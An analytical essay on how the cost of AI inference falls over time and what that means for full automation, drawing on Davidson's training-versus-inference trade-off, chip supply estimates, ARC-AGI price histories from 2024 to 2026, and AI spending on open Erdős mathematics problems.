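Denain thinks models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well they are trained. If so, the savings from smaller models, which have contributed much of the decline so far, will end at some point. The minimum size may be larger for the last tasks to be automated than for exam questions, because someone who can't specify a job in detail needs a model with broad knowledge and good judgement.

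Denain also thinks that small distilled models are more brittle and that benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities. A small model that matches a large one on GPQA Diamond may fail when a real job includes something unfamiliar. The price of reaching a given score then falls faster than the price of doing the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. If prices fell 10-fold a year on the benchmark but 3-fold on real jobs, someone who expected parity in two years based on the benchmark would wait more than four.

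Zhu's study contains some evidence of this kind of distortion. Of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test, six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if test questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it made the distances between them worth less. Under two of Zhu's three methods, the yearly price decline dropped from 53–59 percent to about 30 percent. Under the third, the main one, the change was too small to be sure of. Leaked questions aren't the only possible cause, since models from different years differ in other ways.

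A shortage of chips could keep prices up even while the cost of running a model falls. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. In a year, the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold and raw computing power 2.6-fold. If demand for agents grows more than 4.6-fold a year, sellers have little reason to pass on their savings. Zhu's index did not decline in early 2026, which would fit either a shortage or a pause between important releases. Full automation would make the shortage worse, because AI that could replace most workers would create huge demand for chips.

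Developers also have less reason to make models cheaper for rare tasks. Millions of people ask science questions and write code, so a cheaper model for those tasks soon pays for itself. A task that only a few hundred specialists perform may get cheaper only as a by-product of general progress. Nobody has measured price declines for such tasks, and many of the hardest tasks may be of this kind.

Most importantly, the price of a task can't start to fall until some model can do it. The formula for the wait starts from that first success, so it can't be used to predict when the first success will happen.

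However, the date of the first success depends partly on how much people will spend. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving a problem and each attempt costs $5, a success costs $500,000 on average. A tester with a budget of $1,000 will almost certainly record a failure. After three years of tenfold annual price declines, the same success would cost $500 on average, and the task would seem to that tester to have gone straight from impossible to cheap.

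## The case that compute for running models can replace compute for training them

If the date of a first success depends partly on how much people will spend, a developer with enough chips can train a weaker model and run it for much longer on each task, rather than wait for the best possible model. On this view, inference compute brings full automation closer because it replaces part of the training run.

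### Davidson's trade

In the 2023 work that defined the effective FLOP gap, Davidson argued that longer thinking or repeated attempts could make up for a training run that was too small. For example, a developer might train a model with a tenth of the compute that AGI requires, then give it 100 times as long to think.

Training a large model takes so many chips that its developer could afterwards use them to run a huge number of copies. Suppose a developer stops training at 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of what Davidson thinks AGI takes to train. The same chips could then supply as much inference compute as 100 billion AGIs would need. If the weaker model needs 100 times as much inference compute as an AGI to do the same work, the developer gets the output of 1 billion AGIs. Only tens of thousands of people were working on the algorithms of leading AI systems when Davidson wrote, so even a small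 part of that output would transform AI research.

He guessed that the trade could shrink the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more. When he added it to the Full Takeoff Model, his economic simulation, full automation arrived about five years earlier on his best-guess inputs. This is consistent with a simpler version of his model, where the largest training run grows by about 0.5 OOM a year, so a reduction of 1 to 3 OOMs brings full automation forward by two to six years.

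Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do every task without trading extra inference compute for training compute, so the trade doesn't change the effective FLOP gap itself. It changes how much of the gap a developer has to cross. If extra inference saves 2 OOMs of training compute at the top of the gap and none at the 20 percent mark, 2 of the 4 OOMs remain, but if it saves 2 OOMs at both ends, the distance is still 4. Buyers can use repeated attempts on easier tasks too, so the lower end probably moves somewhat. But Davidson puts the 20 percent mark at 1e32 FLOP, and a training run of that size leaves a ten-thousandth as many chips for running models as one of 1e36 FLOP, so there is less inference compute to trade.

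### How much inference replaces how much training

Davidson's evidence came from 2021 and 2022. In his main example, OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. The larger model would use about 30 times as much compute for each token, so 100 answers from the small model take only about three times as much inference compute as one answer from the large one, plus the compute needed to choose between them. If both models train on the same amount of text, the small one needs a thirtieth of the training compute.

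Davidson also cites Jones's 2021 experiments with board-game programs. Ord draws on these experiments and a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He estimates that using ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as using roughly 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute.

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), written for Epoch AI, compared five techniques. One is to train a small model on more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, which reduces the compute needed for each later use. Another is repeated sampling with a filter, which saves about 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute for about 1.5 OOMs more inference. Villalobos and Atkinson declined to give a single exchange rate because techniques and subjects differed so much.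 As a rule of thumb, they suggested that each technique saves around 1 OOM of training compute, a figure repeated in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Combining techniques could trade 2 to 3 OOMs.

So the upper end of Davidson's range already requires several techniques to work together. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, compute for running models can replace training compute only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude, and returns diminish outside it. Villalobos and Atkinson found that this span widened with scale for some techniques and narrowed for others, so it is hard to say how wide it would be for a model near AGI.

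A newer measurement includes reasoning models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared models with different amounts of training compute on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70 percent, models in one band needed 111,300 inference tokens, while those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 OOMs. (MIRI gives 1.4, which doesn't match its own token counts.)

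The trade may be better when measured in FLOP rather than tokens, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about a third of the size, using 14 times the tokens takes only four or five times the inference compute. But the models in the two bands probably also differ in age and training methods, and the comparison uses only one score on one exam.

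The exchange rate looks even better for reinforcement learning (RL). Ord's estimate of the poor returns to RL implies that a developer short of training compute can use 100 times less compute for RL and make up for it with 10 times more for inference, at least on competition mathematics.

All these results come from games, exams and similar problems with definite answers. Full automation is a much stricter test because it requires AI to do every task. Suppose extra inference reduces the training compute needed for 99 percent of tasks by 2 OOMs but doesn't reduce it for the other 1 percent, perhaps because nobody can tell good answers to those tasks from bad ones. AI could then do 99 percent of tasks with a training run 100 times smaller, but doing all of them would take as large a run as before.

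Davidson's model caps how much compute for running models can replace compute for training them. He ranks this cap last among the seven inputs that matter most for the speed of takeoff. If the cap were lower for work that is hard to check, it would probably matter more, because that work may be the last to be automated.

### How many copies the chips can run

The trade also requires spare inference compute. How much there is depends on the size of the training run. If a developer turns all its training chips over to running the finished model:

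copies = T / (t × r × m)

T is the training compute in FLOP, t is the length of the training run in seconds, and r is the compute needed to run one copy, in FLOP per second. The multiplier m is 1 for ordinary tasks and 1,000 for tasks that need a thousand times as much inference compute. Davidson's figures of 1e36 FLOP for T, about 1e7 seconds for t and 1e16 FLOP per second for r give the ten trillion copies mentioned earlier. In the simulation, the largest training run uses only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so all the chips together could run ten times as many copies.

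Davidson acknowledged that his median of 1e36 was high by some forecasters' standards, and others have used figures as low as 3e29. The table applies the formula to several values. The last column assumes that the developer trains with 1/100 of the required compute and makes up for it with 100 times as much inference, as in Davidson's example.

| Training compute for AGI | Copies | Copies if tasks need 1,000 times more inference | Equivalent copies after a run 100 times too small |
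|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 FLOP | 10 trillion | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| 1e31 FLOP | 100 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3e29 FLOP | 3 million | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1e28 FLOP | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |

Each figure in the last column is a ten-thousandth of the figure in the first, because the smaller training run leaves a hundredth as many chips and each task takes 100 times as much chip time. That still leaves a billion workers at 1e36, but at 3e29 it leaves 300, which might be useful to an AI company but are too few to automate an economy.

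Inference compute is "rarely a bottleneck" only if AGI is very hard to train. Davidson warned that if training AGI takes less than 1e28 FLOP, there might not be enough copies to speed up research much. If the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much inference, that threshold rises to 1e31 FLOP.

Davidson simulated a similar case. When he reran the model with a median training requirement of about 1e31, the median time from 20 to 100 percent automation fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. So takeoff is fastest in the scenarios where inference compute is most likely to run short. A large multiplier on the last tasks would lengthen those fast takeoffs and have little effect on the slow ones.

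The table may exaggerate the shortage, because it keeps r at 1e16 in every row. A smaller training run usually produces a smaller model, which takes less compute to run. Under a common rule for dividing training compute between a model's size and its data, size grows with the square root of training compute. An AGI trained on 3e29 FLOP would then be about 1,800 times smaller than one trained on 1e36. If r fell in proportion, there would be about 5 billion copies instead of 3 million. With a multiplier of 1,000, there would still be 5 million.

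Whether r falls like that is an open question. It would if the training requirement were low because a modest model was enough, but not if AGI needed a large model that learned quickly from little data, as people do. *Counting AGIs*, which collects estimates of this kind, gives a similarly wide range of outcomes. A hundred million AGIs as productive as typical American workers would be like nearly doubling the US workforce. If AGI takes so much compute to run that only a few copies exist, the world would barely change at first.

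### What the chips of 2026 can run

We can check these figures against actual chip supply without guessing the training requirement. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million digital workers on tasks AI could already do, with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

A year later, Li and Bye (2026) made a similar calculation for the whole world in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits production of AI chips, so they used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent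 can run 168 hours a week, a little over four times as long as a person works, so this would take roughly 33 million to 170 million agents running at a time.

That is at least 60,000 times fewer than Davidson's ten trillion. If every task took 1,000 times as much inference compute, those agents would replace only 140,000 to 700,000 employees, while the United States alone has about 100 million knowledge workers. These figures count hours worked rather than work finished, and agents are often faster than people. Agents also can't yet do many of the jobs in question. But if AI became able to do the hardest tasks within the next few years, it would have to do them on roughly this many chips.

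Li and Bye also show a version of Davidson's trade that is available now. On the same hardware, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, could supply as many hours of work as 8 billion full-time workers, which is 11 to 57 times what the top models could supply. A buyer whose task takes the cheaper model five times as long still gets more done with it, but the extra hours don't help with tasks it can't do at all.

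Long tasks may also take more compute for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many output tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 percent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate with a large open model called Kimi K2.6. When each request contained 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more like an agent late in a long task, they could generate only 500 million, a fortieth as many, because they have to process all that text and keep it in memory. Spreading the work over several shorter attempts would avoid some of this extra compute, on tasks that allow it.

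Demand appears to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI projected that the chips' capacity to serve a model of fixed size would grow 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens Google processes had been growing about tenfold a year, as had an estimate of the world total. Token counts are a poor measure of compute, since many tokens come from small models. Still, Epoch AI expected a shortage soon, especially for agents. It expected prices for the best models to rise and most everyday users to move to cheaper ones.

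Since then, supply has grown faster than that projection. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used chip sales and an index of how well each chip serves models to calculate the 4.6-fold increase in agent capacity. At that rate, supply would grow a thousandfold in four and a half years. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year according to Juniewicz and You (2026) in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If capacity grew only that fast, a thousandfold increase would take seven and a half years. Better algorithms would shorten these times, as they shorten the time prices take to fall.

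Use by the heaviest users is growing much faster than either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a growth rate that would multiply spending about 4,000-fold if it lasted a year. It can't last, because if all users grew that fast, a year's growth in the world's agent capacity would cover little more than two months of growth in use.

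The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the median stayed around $150 a day from June into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a more capable model raised the demand for inference because people found more work worth giving it. That would count against expecting a large surplus of chips when AI reaches the last tasks, since by then AI will be able to do almost everything else and people will want chips for all of it.

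The figures don't show how much of the increase came from more tasks and how much from more compute per task. A given increase in compute uses just as much of the chip supply in either case.

### Rare tasks and common ones

Total demand for inference compute is a sum over every kind of task:

total inference compute = Σ (number of tasks × inference compute per task)

A task that takes 1,000 times as much compute as usual therefore uses little of the supply if it is rare enough. Suppose AI normally needs the equivalent of one full-time agent to replace each of 100 million knowledge workers. If one hour of their work in 100,000 needs 1,000 times as much inference, total demand rises by about 1 percent. If one hour in 100 does, demand rises elevenfold, to about 1.1 billion agent equivalents, which is more than Li and Bye's highest estimate for the top models. The hard 1 percent of hours accounts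 for 91 percent of that demand.

For some hard tasks, one success is enough. Once a model has proved a theorem or designed a better chip, everyone can use the result, so even a one-time cost of millions of dollars is trivial compared with the world's spending on AI. But diagnosing an unusual illness or arguing a difficult court case has to be done again for each new patient or client.

The number of hard tasks may also grow as displaced workers move into them, as in the earlier example of e-mail and code. When AI does half of all tasks, twice as many people are available for each remaining task, and when it does 99 percent, 100 times as many are available. If all 100 million workers in the example moved into the hard 1 percent, replacing them would take 100 billion agent equivalents. Davidson's ten trillion copies would easily cover that, but the chips that Li and Bye expect by 2027 would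 supply less than 1 percent of it.

That is an extreme case. The world may not want 100 times as many court cases, and many displaced workers would move to physical work or stop working. But where more output is always welcome, as in scientific research, a task that is rare today may not be rare by the time AI can do it.

How often people need a task also affects whether it makes sense to use training or inference for it. Suppose a developer wants to complete V tasks with as little compute as possible. T is the training compute and I is the inference compute per task, and raising T by 1 OOM lowers I by a OOMs:

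total compute = T + V × I, where I = K / T^a

K is a constant that reflects how hard the task is. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives:

T = a × V × I

At Ord's rate, where ten times more inference is worth 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training, a is between 1 and 2. Total compute is then lowest when training uses one to two times as much compute as all later inference. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* uses the simplest case, where a is 1. A developer can double its output by running twice as many copies, or by training with twice as much compute so that each copy needs half as much inference. Doing both quadruples the output for twice the compute, because every copy benefits from the same training run.

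When a is 1, the best T grows with the square root of V. A task that people need 100 times as often justifies ten times as much training compute and a tenth as much inference per task. For rare tasks, the calculation favours a smaller training run and more inference, so using a lot of inference per success may minimise the total compute. In practice, developers train one model for many purposes, and demand for the common tasks justifies the training. For rare tasks, they have to rely on whatever abilities the model happens to have, and on extra inference where that can make up the difference.

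While chips are scarce, a task that takes 1,000 times the usual inference displaces 1,000 ordinary tasks, so it is worth doing only if its result is worth more than all of theirs combined. AI research probably meets that condition, since a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for all later work, and AI companies already own the chips. They could therefore use Davidson's trade to automate much of AI research well before anyone used it for the hardest legal or medical work, and the resulting models might then need far less inference to do the remaining tasks.

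## What happened to the cost of solving abstract-reasoning puzzles, 2024 to 2026

When AI first succeeds at a task at a high price, Ord expects the price to stay high for years, while Denain expects it to fall quickly. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, is an unusually well-documented test of these views, because AI's first good results on it were very expensive and ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, publishes costs as well as scores.

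### Puzzles that people find easy

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of these puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He wanted to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has two tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that solvers need only simple arithmetic and ideas that children usually have before the age of four, such as what counts as an object.

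Two people who tried the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them they solved all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored zero on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, while paying a person to solve the puzzles costs roughly $5 each. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, are harder, but at least two members of the public solved each one without training.

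### Three prices for one run

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The preview scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times the compute. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per puzzle.

The cost of that run depends on the price of a token, and OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize therefore borrowed prices from other models and changed them twice:

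- The first published figure, usually given as about $3,000 a puzzle, matches the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1's output. At that price the exact figure is $3,420.
- On 24 March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1. One row of its table still uses that price, which works out at about $600 per million tokens. The 1,024-sample run would then have cost $34,200 a puzzle, which is the source of the $30,000 figure that circulated in April.
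- On 10 December 2025, it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the current figure of $4,560, often rounded to $4,500.

The $34,200 figure is probably the least reliable. If o1-pro's price already covered extra hidden computation for each answer, applying it to every token from 1,024 samples counts some of the compute twice. The revisions also don't change how much compute the puzzles took, since the number of tokens stayed the same.

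Even at the current price, raising the total spent on 100 puzzles from $2,680 to $456,000 let the preview solve only about 12 more, at about $38,000 per additional solution. At 6 samples, a puzzle cost $27, about five times what a person charged. ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of cheap competition entries could already score 81 percent on its private puzzles. A buyer willing to wait could therefore have had most of the puzzles solved for much less than the record price.

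The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it had previewed in December, and it did worse on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41 percent at the low reasoning setting and 53 percent at the medium one. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored less than 3 percent. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and gave it less inference compute than the preview. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, but did not train the released model on them directly.

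### From thousands of dollars to two cents

A year after the preview, in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a puzzle. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a newsletter article about the release, compared this with roughly $4,500 a puzzle for a score of 88 percent a year earlier. By that comparison, the price had fallen almost 400-fold, although paying a person to solve a puzzle still cost less than half as much as using the model.

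In 2026, AI became far cheaper than people at solving these puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 percent at its low reasoning setting for $0.67 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that at the end of July a small Chinese model scored 89.0 percent for $0.02 a puzzle.

The table shows the yearly fall in cost under each estimate of the preview's price. GPT-5.2 Pro came out about a year after the preview, and the DeepSeek model about 1.6 years after.

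| Price per million tokens | Preview, 1,024 samples | Yearly fall to GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 | Yearly fall to DeepSeek at $0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $3,420 | 290-fold | 1,800-fold |
| $80 | $4,560 | 390-fold | 2,100-fold |
| $600 | $34,200 | 2,900-fold | 7,400-fold |

These rates are far higher than the average of 13-fold a year that Roodman found across several benchmarks, partly because they start from a wasteful run. The 6-sample run is a fairer starting point. If its tokens cost $80 per million, the price per puzzle fell from $27 to two cents, or about 90-fold a year, while the score rose from 75.7 to 89 percent. The fall is about 70-fold a year at $60 per million and about 300-fold at $600.

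Even the slowest of these rates is faster than the roughly threefold yearly improvement in efficiency that Ord assumes. The cost ratio began at about 900 ($4,560 against $5). It would have taken about six years to reach 1 if it had fallen threefold a year, and three years if it had fallen tenfold. Instead, it fell to 0.004 in less than 20 months. On this benchmark, Denain was right that the first price is a poor guide to what the same work will cost two years later, but his estimate of a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall was too low.

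Costs on ARC-AGI-2 followed a similar pattern. In late 2025, the company Poetiq built a refinement harness, software that has a model propose a solution, then repeatedly check and revise it. Chollet and colleagues report that it raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 percent and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. By the end of July 2026, the DeepSeek model scored 61.4 percent at four cents a puzzle, nearly 800 times less than Gemini 3 Pro with the harness.

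The leading models scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten models from July to November 2026, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, that score above 90 percent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 has the highest ARC-AGI-2 score, 95.8 percent.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched a third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles with 135 simple games that have no instructions. The player must work out what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Scores compare the number of actions a player takes to complete each level with the median for people who completed it, so a system that wins by trying everything scores poorly.

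At launch, every leading model scored below 1 percent. R&D World reports a top score of 0.50 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6, but a repost of the launch leaderboard on Elektrine lists that model at 0.2 percent. The reposted leaderboard also lists costs between $2,200 and $8,900 for the four leading models' runs.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why the next two models also failed. They often identified what an action did, such as rotating an object, but didn't work out how it helped to win the game. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and a model that beat the first level by luck would carry its wrong theory into the second. More attempts of the same kind would not have corrected these mistakes cheaply. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5 percent in a run that cost about $10,000.

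Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in September, less than six months after the benchmark's launch, and GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent in November.

These last two scores depend on the software around the model, which ARC Prize calls a harness. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called a provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results of both at six levels of reasoning effort:

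| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The best standard run scored 62.7 percent and cost $26,098, while the best adapter run scored 99.9 percent and cost $18,817. With the adapter, each increase in reasoning effort made the run cheaper, probably because a model that reasons more before acting needs fewer actions, and so fewer requests in which it has to reread what has happened so far. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

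People were still cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is $12.78 per attempt, or $17.78 per game if they completed every one. The $18,817 run covered only the semi-private games among the 135. Even if it had covered all 135, it would have cost $139 a game, about eight times as much as a person. If the semi-private set had 50 games, the run would have cost $376 a game, about 21 times as much. Counting people's failures narrows the difference somewhat. If they completed only half the games they attempted, each completed game would cost about $31.

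ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. This figure shows how efficient brains are, but hiring a person costs more.

AI solved the games at a cost ratio well above 1, as it had with the first puzzles. It is too early to know how long that will last, but there is already a sign that the cost is falling. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's competition on these games in December with a score of 72.56 percent, using open-source software that runs offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the compute limit for competition entries as $50 for 120 tasks. If that limit applied to the games, the winning entry cost at most 42 cents a game, although it scored well below Astra and on a different set of games.

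### Spending, models and software

The first successes involved high spending, but that explains only a small part of the progress. On ARC-AGI-1, using 172 times as much compute raised the o3 preview's score by 12 points. The change of model mattered far more. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent, and ARC Prize was confident that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 close to o3's results.

The ARC-AGI-2 competition gives the cleanest evidence because it limits entrants' spending. The 2025 winner scored 24 percent at 20 cents a puzzle. In 2026, according to Faisal, four teams passed 85 percent, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent. If the $50 spending limit was unchanged from 2025, Chen spent at most about twice as much per puzzle as the previous winner. If so, nearly all of the 67-point gain must have come from better models and methods.

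Results on ARC-AGI-3 let us partly separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. With the standard harness, going from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra raised the best score by 55 points, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. Adding the adapter raised Astra's score by another 37 points and lowered the cost. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier test on GPT-5.6 of the same two features, keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation. If that tripling applied to the 7.8 percent score, GPT-5.6 would have reached only about 23 percent, so the software alone would not have brought it to Astra's level.

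The split differs between developers. Faisal reports that, with the standard harness, GPT-6.2 scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent. Fable ranks first on that measure, but GPT-6.2 ranks first by adapter scores. The adapter scores are probably the better guide to when AI can do a job, because an employer would use whatever software works best, and people also keep their train of thought between moves.

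These comparisons exclude training compute. GPT-6 Astra may have needed a much larger training run than GPT-5.6, and the small models that now solve the puzzles for cents may have been trained using larger ones. Some of the fall in inference cost could therefore come from shifting compute from each attempt into training. If so, each puzzle is still cheaper to solve, but the total compute needed, including training, fell by less than the price did.

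### How far the puzzles resemble the last tasks

There is good reason to think ARC-AGI is informative about the tail of hardest tasks. Chollet chose puzzles that AI couldn't do, and for five years larger models made little difference. ARC Prize then twice replaced a benchmark with one that current models failed almost completely. Each time, the period when models failed the new puzzles or solved them only at high cost was short. If hard tasks in general stayed expensive, ARC-AGI is one of the places where we would expect to see it.

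But developers had unusual reasons to work on these puzzles. The benchmark was public and famous, with large prizes. Faisal counts 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams in the two 2026 competitions. The Decoder argued in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* that AI companies were tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic. ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles secret, so nobody can memorise the answers, but developers can train on any number of similar puzzles. The 2025 winners relied heavily on artificial puzzles they had generated themselves. Chollet and colleagues warned in January 2026 that such preparation was producing a new form of overfitting, in which a model does well because its training covered that type of problem.

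Developers don't give rare specialist work the attention they give ARC-AGI, and ARC-AGI results don't show how much more slowly the price of such work might fall. Estimating that would require a comparable price record for a task on which no developer was trying to improve performance.

The puzzles are also easy to check. A program can test a proposed rule on the example pairs and reject it if it gets any of them wrong. A wrong rule can still fit all the examples, but the test lets refinement software discard most bad ideas without asking a person. Chollet and colleagues thought that AI could reliably automate tasks only where models had enough relevant knowledge and something provided this kind of feedback. They added that building such checks is expensive, specialised work. The price per puzzle leaves out this cost too.

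The puzzles never needed much computation. A tiny model, with 7 million parameters, scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025. Another system, with only 76,000 parameters, started from scratch on each puzzle and scored 20 percent, taking about 20 minutes a puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. Chollet and colleagues also describe a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while the more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The o3 preview used an average of 57 million tokens per puzzle, on puzzles that a child might solve, so later models had a lot of waste to remove. Much of the computation may be necessary for work that takes an expert months, which would leave the price less room to fall. But $4,560, about 900 times the $5 a person would charge for a puzzle, could still be far less than an expert would charge for months of work.

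## What AI spends on open mathematics problems and research engineering

Open problems in mathematics are a better proxy than ARC-AGI puzzles for the last tasks AI will learn to do, because people find the puzzles easy but have failed to solve the open problems, sometimes for decades. Open problems are also relevant when a model fails and buyers must choose between paying for more attempts and waiting for a better model.

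### Counting the failures

AI companies usually announce the problems their models solve and say little about the ones they don't. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, counts both. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. He picked 68 conjectures that he thought were especially hard and interesting, each important enough that a person who settled it could publish in a leading journal.

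Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. Problem 74, about how many colours it takes to colour certain networks, cost $218, and problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, cost $247. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

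Adamczewski and Bloom then had Astra try again, less systematically and often with more money. Counting every attempt, it solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The 14 successful runs account for about $4,600 of that, or 2 percent. Someone who already knew that Astra could solve problem 74 could have gotten a solution for a couple of hundred dollars, but finding out which problems it could solve meant paying for more than 170 failures.

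Spending more solved more problems, but the cost per solution rose steeply. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution in the main run cost roughly $10,000, which is $300 per attempt divided by a 3 percent success rate. The true figure is a little higher because they metered Astra at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half Astra's own. Unsuccessful attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each, and the whole run cost about $37,000. The run also produced a third solution, a disproof of problem 1, which they left out of the score because it cost $405. Including the third solution, the run cost about $12,000 per solution. The remaining attempts cost around $180,000 and solved only two more problems, at about $90,000 each.

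The failures also give some idea of what further spending would achieve. If Astra's average chance of solving one of the 56 unsolved problems were 2 percent per attempt, it would have had a 97 percent chance of solving at least one in its 172 attempts, so the average is probably lower. A failed attempt cost roughly $1,200. At a 1 percent chance per attempt, a solution would cost about $120,000, and at 1 in 10,000, about $12 million. But we can't tell which problems are worth the money, because a model with a 20 percent chance of solving a problem would still fail three times in a row about half the time.

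Problem 74 offers the best comparison between models. Astra solved it on every attempt. Sol failed with a $300 budget, which bought about twice as many tokens as Astra used in its most expensive solution and about 12 times as many as in its cheapest. One failure doesn't prove that Sol could never solve the problem, but a buyer using Sol would have had to guess whether to spend another $300 or another $300,000.

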